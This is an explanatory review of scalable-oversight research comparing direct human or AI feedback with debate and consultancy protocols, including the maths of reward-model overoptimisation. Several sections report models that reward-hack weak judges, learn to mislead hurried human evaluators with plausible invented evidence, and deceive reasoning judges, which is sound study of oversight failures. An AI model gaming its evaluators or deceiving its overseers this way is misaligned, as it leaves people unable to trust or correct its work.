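# Direct human feedback, debate and other oversight protocols as models outgrow their evaluators

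## What is being compared, and what would a change of ranking look like?

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Then a judge, which may be a person or another model, marks some of its answers as better than others, and training makes answers of the better kind more likely. This works as long as the judge can tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight is the study of what to do when the judge no longer can, because the model knows more or reasons better. Its best-known proposal is debate, in which two models argue against each other and the judge decides who won. Experiments are needed to find out whether debate works better than judging answers directly, and whether that depends on how far the model has outgrown the judge. These experiments vary and measure quite different things, so the terms need some care.

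### Learning from a judge's ratings

In direct feedback, the judge rates a model's answer without help from an opposing model. The standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its modern version goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one they preferred. A separate network learned to predict their picks, and the robot or game player trained on the predicted scores. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to write a scoring rule for.

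For language models, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three stages. Developers fine-tune the model on good answers written by people. Then raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. In one of their examples the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the information may be out of date, and the rater prefers the Ramaphosa answer. From many such pairs a reward model learns to give every answer a score r, fitted so that

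P(rater prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The reward model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If A scores 1.5 higher than B, it predicts that the rater will prefer A about 82 per cent of the time. In the last stage, the policy update, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards the answers that scored well. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the starting model, because the reward model copies the raters imperfectly and a language model that moves far enough will produce answers that score well without being good.

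Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same method but replaces the human rater with a language model. It is appealing largely because it is cheaper. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a model's costs less than a cent. An early comparison, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), found that people liked the results of the two methods about equally on three text-generation tasks. Having the labelling model assign rewards directly, without a separate reward model, worked even better.

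As a rule of thumb, Lambert calls human labels noisy with little bias, and model labels consistent but more biased. The difference matters for training because random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, while a model can learn a consistent bias.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model in training raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. Typical examples are flattery and long, confident answers that score well but don't help the user. The reward keeps climbing while the real quality of the answers rises for a time, levels off and then falls. Unlike a model that has memorised its training examples, this model also gets better at pleasing the judge on new questions, but the answers that please the judge are no longer reliably right.

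### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the point where direct feedback stops working. People can demonstrate some tasks for a model to copy. They cannot perform others, like the backflip, but can recognise when they are done correctly. For still others, a person may be unable to tell whether a finished answer is right, because the flaw is too subtle to notice unaided. The paper proposes rewarding another model for pointing the flaw out.

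"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the protocol with two models, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would probably pick Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge only has to assess the point on which the models still disagree, without surveying every holiday destination.

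Irving and colleagues meant debate as a way of training models, not of getting better answers out of finished ones. Copies of the same model would play a zero-sum debate game against each other repeatedly, much as Go programs learn. After training, the model can answer without debating. If training has worked, it has learned which answers survive an opponent. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in such a game, a claim that Irving and colleagues state explicitly and call an empirical question. They also use computational complexity to argue that debate could settle harder questions than direct judging. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language statement published alongside the paper, conceded that people might turn out to be poor judges of even the simplest disputed facts, or might believe whatever they want to believe.

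In later debate experiments, either two models defend rival answers, as Alice and Bob do, or a proposer gives an answer and a critic attacks it.

### Four ways to widen the gap

The gap is how far the model being judged exceeds the judge in information, skill or persuasiveness. Researchers cannot yet run experiments in which a human judges a vastly superhuman model, so they create a gap in other ways.

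Researchers can hide information from the judge. OpenAI's first test used images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were picked at random and 88.9 per cent when two opposing debaters picked them. OpenAI acknowledged that the judge's lack of information was a substitute for a lack of capability. Most later versions hide an article from the judge and let the debaters quote from it.

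Researchers can use a weaker judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) kept Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater in its main experiments and tried four models as judges, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. On the mathematics and logic questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so any gap between them was only in skill.

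They can also keep the judge and bring in stronger arguers, or keep the same models too and optimise the arguments harder against that particular judge. One way to do this is best-of-N, which draws N arguments and keeps the one a scorer rates highest. Reinforcement learning takes more compute and, as Lambert notes, typically moves a model much further from where it started.

There is no good reason to expect these four to agree. If the judge lacks only access to an article, one honest quotation can close the gap, provided the judge can trust the quotation and reason about it. Nothing comparable closes a gap in skill, because a judge who cannot follow a proof may not be able to follow an argument about it either. Weakening the judge makes every task harder, including reading the debate. The effect of stronger arguers depends on the protocol, because both sides of a debate improve together,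 whereas in consultancy a single model argues unopposed and improves alone. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Optimisation against a fixed judge is perhaps the most worrying of the four, since it can make a model better at exploiting that judge's blind spots without the model knowing anything more about the question.

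### Three outcomes that can disagree

Experiments also differ in how they measure success. One measure is judge accuracy, which is how often the verdict matches the known correct answer. Another is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, which is calculated only from cases where the model was wrong. A third is the quality of the model after training, which is what developers ultimately want but takes the most resources to measure.

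These can rank the same two protocols differently, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that under direct feedback the judge accepts 90 per cent of the model's answers, whether they are right or wrong. Under debate it accepts 80 per cent of the right ones and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. On wrong answers accepted, debate is far ahead. On accuracy it depends on how often the model is right in the first place:

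- If the model is right 60 per cent of the time, judge accuracy is 58 per cent under direct feedback and 68 under debate.
- At 80 per cent the two tie at 74.
- At 90 per cent direct feedback leads, 82 to 77.

So a judge who approves everything appears to improve as the model does, even though it detects no errors. The numbers are made up, but the pattern is plausible. When Kenton and colleagues let models choose which answer to defend, a lone model convinced the judge equally well whether its choice was right or wrong. In a debate, the judge did slightly worse when the model had chosen the right answer but was much better at catching wrong choices.

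A protocol's value for training depends on how much more often it rewards right answers than wrong ones. In the invented case, that difference is zero under direct feedback and 30 percentage points under debate, even where the two are equally accurate. A harsh judge who accepted 30 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones would have low accuracy on a model that is usually right, but would still train it towards right answers.

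These rates also change once training begins, because the model adapts to the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, describes an experiment designed to observe this. A weaker model judged answers to mathematics problems and was not updated while the other model trained against it. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. The researchers separately tracked the reward, the judge's agreement with an answer key and the trained model's accuracy. Of these three measures, only the reward keeps rising when the model is hacking the judge, and it is the only one a developer without an answer key would see.

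### Crossovers and widening leads

A crossover is a change in which protocol ranks first as the gap grows. Take these invented scores, in per cent:

| Protocol | Small gap | Medium gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct feedback | 80 | 70 | 55 |
| Debate | 76 | 72 | 66 |

Direct feedback leads by 4 points at the small gap and trails by 2 at the medium one. If both scores change in a straight line between the two gaps, the lead shrinks by 6 points and reaches zero two thirds of the way across, where both protocols score about 73.3.

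Compare a case with the same direct feedback and a better debate protocol:

| Protocol | Small gap | Medium gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct feedback | 80 | 70 | 55 |
| Debate | 82 | 78 | 74 |

Here debate leads by 2, then 8, then 19 points. Direct feedback falls further behind as the gap between model and evaluator grows, but the ranking never changes, and a developer would choose debate throughout, cost aside. The two protocols could also start level and then separate. That would fit the idea that direct feedback is as good as debate while the gap between model and evaluator is small, but it would still not be a crossover.

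Telling these apart requires data at small gaps as well as large ones, and enough judgements at each. An experiment that covered only the medium and large gaps of the first table would show debate ahead by 2 and then 11 points. That would look like a widening lead, because the experiment left out the small gap, where direct feedback is ahead by 4. With 500 independent judgements behind each percentage, the standard error on the difference between two protocols is nearly 3 points. Debate's 11-point lead would be solid, but direct feedback's 4-point lead could easily be luck. It would take roughly 850 judgements per protocol to bring that lead to twice its standard error.

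The ranking of protocols changed in at least one real experiment, though it did not compare these two. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a method in which the models work through their disagreement step by step towards a consensus. The collaborative method came out 6.3 per cent ahead on average with the weakest judge, but fell behind by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent with two stronger judges. Debate therefore lost where the gap between judge and models was widest, which is the opposite of what its supporters would hope. The experiment used only one pair of arguing models, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but gives little evidence of how common it is.

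"Two thirds of the way from small to medium" means something only if the gap has a scale. Many experiments borrow one from chess. An Elo rating is a skill score computed from wins and losses, and in this field it measures persuasiveness or skill at oversight. In the form used by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a player with rating E_A beats one with rating E_B with probability

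p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400)).

For a 400-point lead the exponent is −1, so p = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91 per cent. A 100-point lead gives 64 per cent and an 800-point lead gives 99 per cent. If the small, medium and large gaps in the first table were leads of 0, 400 and 800 points, the crossing would fall at about 267 points, where the stronger side wins 82 per cent of the time. The 400 and the base of ten are only chess conventions. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that reward scores in RLHF work the same way. A 400-point Elo lead corresponds to a difference of about 2.3 in the reward formula given earlier. When a judge's preferences decide who wins, a high rating means that the judge finds the model convincing, which doesn't guarantee that the model is right.

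### Models in place of human judges

In most of these experiments, a weak language model stands in for the human judge, because it is cheap and fast and researchers can choose how weak to make it. Kenton and colleagues made around five million model calls for their 2024 study, which no panel of people could match.

How well the substitution works is uncertain. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of debate, on little-known scientific and technical topics, before 507 people and a range of models. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while other human judges, who saw a single model arguing alone, ended about as accurate as they began. Results for the model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to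 79.0, though that fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The contrast is less clear than the title suggests, because the researchers had arranged for about half of the people to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, whereas these two models were already right about 85 per cent of the time and had much less to gain. Still, the same kind of debate seems to have helped one model judge and may have harmed another, so a result from any single model is an unreliable guide to what people would do. Kenton and colleagues suggest that models might do worse than people here because their training contains many questions to answer directly and probably very few debates to judge.

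## Which experimental baseline stands for direct human feedback?

Debate experiments rarely include RLHF itself, because most researchers wanted to test debate without training anything. Instead, they have compared debate with direct answering, answer-only grading, assigned consultancy, open consultancy and, most recently, training a single model against a judge. The same debate score can look like a success or a failure depending on the baseline.

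### Judging without an argument

In direct answering, the judge picks from the possible answers to a question with no help from another model, which measures what the judge can do alone. Kenton and colleagues (2024) treated this as a score that any form of oversight ought to beat, not as a form of oversight itself. The score is hard to beat when the judge can see everything, but very easy to beat when the experiment hides an article, because the judge is then mostly guessing. Kenton and colleagues therefore added a version in which the judge reads the article. Carro and colleagues replaced the separate baseline by asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate, which also shows how often judges abandon a correct answer.

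Direct answering has little in common with RLHF, because the judge never rates a model's work. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) compares direct answering to supervised learning, where a model does best by giving whatever answer the judge already believed.

Answer-only grading comes closer to direct human feedback. The judge sees the question and one model's answer, and marks the answer right or wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) treats this as the simplest case of a language model assigning rewards. Comparing it with a version that adds a critic isolates the critic's contribution.

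They also warn that it falls short of a full RLHF pipeline, and two of the differences seem important here. A grader decides whether an answer is correct, whereas an RLHF rater decides which of two answers is better and may well prefer one wrong answer to another. Also, the model in a grading experiment has not trained against that judge, so it has had no chance to learn what the judge overlooks.

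### Assigned consultancy

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst-case form of RLHF, in which the model sometimes tries to mislead the rater. A single consultant argues for an answer that the experimenters pick at random from one right answer and one wrong one. The judge can ask the consultant questions before deciding which answer is right.

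The questions were about science fiction stories, averaging about 28,000 characters, which the judge could not read. Debaters could write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation from the story. A consultant got twice as much, so the judge had the same amount to read per round under both protocols. Nineteen people argued and judged, twelve of them from New York University's debate team. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the arguer, with people still judging.

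| Who argued | Judge accuracy, debate | Judge accuracy, consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

The 10-point difference for human arguers is based on 154 debates and 96 consultancies and only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.04). There was no detectable difference for GPT-4, apparently because GPT-4 consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge only 13 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for human consultants. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 argued for the right answer (74 per cent) than when it argued for the wrong one.

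These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 is several generations old, and the researchers added consultancy months after they began collecting debates, with a changing group of participants. But Julian Michael described the consultancy baseline as the "stand in for RLHF" in a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, and Carro and colleagues were still using it that way in 2026.

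Consultancy is a useful control in some ways. Both protocols start from even odds, so the judge gains nothing by trusting the consultant by default, and any accuracy above 50 per cent has to come from the exchange. This differs from RLHF, where a trained model is usually right more than half the time, as Michael and colleagues acknowledged.

A less obvious problem is that debate differs from assigned consultancy in two ways at once, because the judge hears both sides and the sides answer each other. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point to a variant that separates the two. In double consultancy, which Arnesen and colleagues introduced in 2024, the judge reads a case for each answer but neither consultant replies to the other. It was the strongest baseline Arnesen and colleagues tried, so part of debate's advantage over assigned consultancy may come just from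 hearing both sides.

### Open consultancy

In open consultancy the model argues for the answer it has chosen itself. Fabien Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that debate researchers should use this as their baseline, and specified it as a training method:

1. The model picks a side and writes a justification for it.
2. A non-expert judge reads the justification and estimates how likely that side is to be correct.
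3. The estimate becomes the model's reward.

After training, the side that the model picks is the final answer, and the judge has no further part in it.

Roger defends letting an untrustworthy model choose which answer to argue for, because its reward depends only on convincing the judge. Let c_right be how convincing the best available case for the right answer is, and c_wrong the same for the wrong answer. If c_right is larger, a model earns more by arguing for the truth, and training will push it that way whatever its private aims. If the two are equal, a dishonest model can get the question wrong every time, while assigned consultancy would still be right half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew the two were equal would toss a coin instead of asking a model. That only helps if the judge can recognise such questions, which seems doubtful when the model knows far more than the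 judge.

Roger also thinks that open consultancy can beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose the case for the right answer is more convincing on average by a fifth of a standard deviation, but individual judgements vary widely and unpredictably. A debate judge who picks whichever case looks more convincing will be right about 56 per cent of the time. A consultant in training learns that arguing for the right answer scores slightly higher on average, and so argues for it every time. The calculation assumes that putting two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either is, which Roger called somewhat unrealistic.

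A researcher from the earlier debate experiments replied that debate would gain in the same way if used for training, because winning would also teach the model which answer to choose. The fair comparison would then be with a debate-trained model that picks its own answer. Roger accepted the point.

Akbir Khan, the first author of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, raised the more basic objection that how convincing an argument is depends on the protocol. Khan could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert who read only one might accept it. In a debate, the judge compares the two. So c_right could be larger than c_wrong in debate but no larger in consultancy, in which case letting a dishonest model choose its side is the worst option. This looks like the main point on which they disagree.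 Roger called it an empirical question that would depend on the task, and settling it requires training models.

Most experiments with open consultancy don't train anything. Kenton and colleagues (2024) took their existing assigned consultancies and kept those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. Recchia and colleagues, who also used an untrained model, agree that training would make the baseline harder to beat, and add that even the untrained version is hard to beat reliably.

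This is probably the most realistic of the baselines without training. Roger considers it almost the same as ordinary RLHF, except that an RLHF reward model also rewards things other than being convincing and may have learned some of the true answers. It also resembles everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy.

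### One judge, two baselines

An example shows how much the choice of baseline affects the comparison. Suppose a judge accepts whatever a consultant argues for, and a consultant who is free to choose which answer to defend is right on 85 questions out of 100. Suppose also that the judge of a debate is right 75 per cent of the time, whether or not the model's own preferred answer is correct.

| Per 100 questions | Assigned consultancy | Open consultancy | Debate |
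|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | 50% | 85% | 75% |
| Wrong answers the judge catches | 0 of 50 | 0 of 15 | about 11 of 15 |
| Right answers the judge rejects | 0 of 50 | 0 of 85 | about 21 of 85 |

Debate beats assigned consultancy by 25 points and loses to open consultancy by 10, although the judge behaves identically in both consultancies and catches no errors in either. If the model were right 95 per cent of the time, open consultancy would rise to 95 per cent and assigned consultancy would stay at 50. If debate also stayed at 75, an experimenter using the open baseline would see direct feedback's lead over debate grow from 10 points to 20 as the model outgrew the judge.

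The example is close to real cases. According to Michael's talk, the model judge in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* accepted the consultant's answer about 90 per cent of the time. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, the consultants, when free to choose, would have picked the right answer on 71 to 88 per cent of questions, depending on the type of task.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use the same kind of judge to criticise accuracy as a measure. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses its answer and the judge always believes it. With current models, this would beat almost any protocol that relied on a weak judge's own verdict, even though it provides no oversight. They don't think assigned consultancy solves the problem. In their view, showing that debate beats it is close to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half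 the time.

Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log p_true − log p_false.

Here p_true is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after a model has argued for it, and p_false is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after a model has argued for that one. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. For the judge who accepts everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, however often the consultant is right. If the debate judge in the example gave the true answer a probability of 0.75 every time, debate would score log 0.75 − log 0.25, or about 1.10.

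Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 grade-school mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge, using a variant of the measure with a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. Their simplified version of RLHF, in which the judge reads one argument for one answer and rates that answer, scored 1.23, about the same as direct answering. Assigned consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. Debate therefore outscored assigned consultancy by at least 1 point, but simplified RLHF by less than 0.2.

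Some of that contrast may come from the prompts. Only the consultants were told that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues instead blame the back-and-forth between judge and consultant for making the judge easier to manipulate, but Elasky and colleagues found that letting a judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy. The measure also relies on models lying well when prompted to, and GPT-4's poor showing in 2023 is a reason not to assume they will.

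There are still reasonable arguments for assigned consultancy. As the researcher who replied to Roger pointed out, starting from even odds makes it easier to see how much the judge learns from the exchange. It also gives experimenters plenty of wrong answers to study, whereas the free consultant in the example would give only 15 in 100. And a test of oversight has to cover models that are wrong or dishonest, even if today's models are usually neither.

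This is a good argument for including many wrong answers, but a weaker one for averaging them with the right answers into a single score. Recchia and colleagues note that assigned consultancy leaves out the temptation to defer to a model that the judge knows is usually right, which may be the main danger with real evaluators. Its wrong answers may also be too easy to catch. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a model gets wrong on its own are harder than average, whereas random assignment makes it defend wrong answers to easy questions too.

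### Training a single model against a judge

The baseline in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study avoids much of this dispute, because a single model chooses its own answers and trains on the judge's approval. The judge reads the question and the written solution, but not the model's private reasoning. This is very nearly the trained open consultancy that Roger asked for. The debate runs used the same starting model and the same frozen judge, so the main difference was the critic. But debate also had a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and used about half of each batch to train the critic.

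The baseline is still RLAIF rather than RLHF, and the judge grades one solution at a time. Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking which it preferred, which is closer to what human raters do, but the model learned to exploit the judge even faster. The single-solution baseline was therefore harder for debate to beat.

The larger uncertainty is whether the same tricks would fool a person. The judge and the model in training had similar architectures and training data, and the single model learned, among other tricks, to add commentary to its solution written to look like the judge's own. A human rater would probably have noticed that, but people also have blind spots that this experiment could not reveal.

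## What happens to direct feedback when models outgrow the evaluator?

Direct feedback fails mainly through reward hacking, which tends to develop as follows. The judge has a habit that usually leads to the right verdict but sometimes doesn't, such as favouring long answers or trusting anything that quotes a statistic. During training, some of the model's many answers happen to benefit from this habit and get high marks, so the model writes more like them. This may help for a while, because longer answers often are more informative. Further training then pushes the model towards answers for which the habit leads to the wrong verdict, and from then on the marks rise but the answers don't get better. This can happen without the model intending it or knowing that its answers are wrong.

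A judge who cannot follow the work makes more of these errors, so a wider gap between model and judge should make the problem worse, though it is harder to say by how much.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold standard, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones while tracking the gold-standard score.

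One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small reward model chose the best of 10 answers, it picked the correct one, "A sponge". From 100 answers it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge. The gold-standard model scored the sponge at 0.48 and the tornado at −0.34, where zero is the average for the starting model. From 30,000 answers the small model picked one about a pothole. The gold-standard model scored that slightly above the sponge, so its scores for riddles were also imperfect.

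Single questions are erratic like this, but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve. For best-of-N it is

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

R is the gain in gold-standard score over the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, where R = α²/4β.

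With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which takes about 147 answers:

| Answers drawn (N) | d | Gain in gold-standard score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The first ten answers bring most of the benefit, and drawing 60,000 loses a third of the peak gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed that it still fit at up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a similar curve, R = d(α − β ln d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

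A better judge delays the decline. β fell smoothly as Gao and colleagues made the reward model larger. Lowering β to 0.20 in the example raises the peak to 1.25 and moves it from 147 answers to about 1,400. More comparisons also helped, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no explicit law for how much.

A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher level. But its quality peaked at almost the same distance from the start, and it exploited the reward model to about the same extent. This is evidence against the view that a stronger model always exploits a fixed judge sooner. However, the comparison covers only two model sizes, and Gao and colleagues cautioned that neither model was capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model. They expected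 that their curves might not hold for models that were.

The curves also leave out the judge's own mistakes. They show only the harm from a reward model imperfectly copying a judge whose judgments are assumed correct by definition. When a model outgrows the people who rate it, the judge's mistakes are the main concern.

### People with three minutes to decide

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF produces answers that fool real people. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but at about 5,000 tokens it was too long for most people to read in that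 time. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on the same kind of question and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They lacked enough human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

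| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed cannot explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

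Wen and colleagues read the answers to find out why. Before training, the model's invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and some of its arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the invented evidence was plausible and the arguments were consistent. Wrong programs also became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first one.

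When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused the damage, not reinforcement learning itself.

The models had only about 7 billion parameters and were not better than the evaluators at reading or programming. The time limit put the evaluators at a disadvantage, so the experiment is better evidence about hurried evaluators than about evaluators less capable than the model. The programming result also depends on a reward that simulated human checking, though it did so fairly well. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

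Still, the result limits what developers can achieve with the usual remedy, which is often to collect fresh ratings of a model's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a given amount of reinforcement learning into k such rounds improves final quality by βd ln k. Fresh ratings can correct a reward model that predicts people's ratings poorly. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators preferred the new answers, so more ratings from the same people, under the same time limits, would probably have reinforced the problem.

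### Answer if I know, otherwise defer

An evaluator can also fail even when no one has trained a model to exploit them. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. They thought that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts and found a less encouraging explanation for part of the result.

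On questions of factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages than those who answered wrongly, 4.5 on average against 5.6. Those who sent none did best. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. The evidence is only a correlation, and people would naturally send more messages about harder questions. The pattern was also absent from questions about long stories, where participants had no prior knowledge to rely on.

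An example shows why the strategy could look like successful oversight. On 100 questions with two possible answers each, an evaluator who knows 40 of the answers and guesses the other 60 would score about 70 alone. If they instead accept the model's answers on those 60, and the model has the same accuracy q on both groups of questions, the pair gets 40 + 60q right.

| Model alone | Evaluator with model | Model's errors on the 60 | Errors caught on the 60 |
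|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76% | 24 | 0 |
| 80% | 88% | 12 | 0 |
| 95% | 97% | 3 | 0 |

The person and model together beat either one alone at every level, and their joint accuracy rises from 76 to 97 per cent. But the evaluator corrects errors only on the 40 questions they could have answered alone, and the model's errors on those questions fall from 16 in the first row to 2 in the last.

Even that overstates the evaluator's contribution, because a model that is outgrowing someone will probably stop making mistakes about things they know. If it gets all 40 of those right, and 54 of the other 60, it scores 94 with or without the evaluator's help, so the evaluator adds nothing even though accuracy is at its highest.

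Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with questions chosen to be hard for non-specialists. In the first, 192 people discussed questions with GPT-3.5, an old model that was right 75 per cent of the time by itself, and scored only 69 per cent. Another group first read model-written arguments for both answers and scored 73 per cent, which was not detectably different from the model alone. The longer version of the paper adds that reading both sides did improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, where an evaluator's help matters most.

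In the main experiment, people had far more time, about 20 minutes to research each question online. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Before researching a question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. Average accuracy was 73 per cent with the suggestions and 74 per cent without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4's own answers were right 75 per cent of the time, so participants would have done just as well by accepting every answer without research.

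The research made people more confident in the model's answer even when that answer was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One participant, stuck on a legal question, leaned towards the model's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. The evaluators still had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since their confidence rose less when the model was wrong than when it was right.

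Better-qualified evaluators might well have done better. When GPT-4 got a question wrong, domain experts thought only 39 per cent of its research suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer. But a more elaborate protocol would not necessarily have solved the problem. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which any oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy.

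### Models that learn what the grader wants

By 2026, researchers could observe the deliberate exploitation that Gao and colleagues had thought their models were too weak for. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2022 design with newer models. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold standard, and smaller judges learned to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first.

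Models trained against the judges that didn't reason followed the familiar curve. Most eventually reached the highest possible score from their own judge, while their gold-standard score rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, but neither they nor a penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented it.

A model with 8 billion parameters, trained with judges that reasoned, learned to deceive the gold-standard judge instead of doing the tasks. Its gold-standard score kept rising throughout training, so the reasoning judges seemed to have solved the problem until Liu and colleagues read the answers. They found the deception consistently in more than 100 examples, and rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against it didn't help. The same answers also fooled a different judge, GPT-4.1, on a public benchmark, where the small model beat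 the reference model's creative writing about 90 per cent of the time and ranked above much stronger models.

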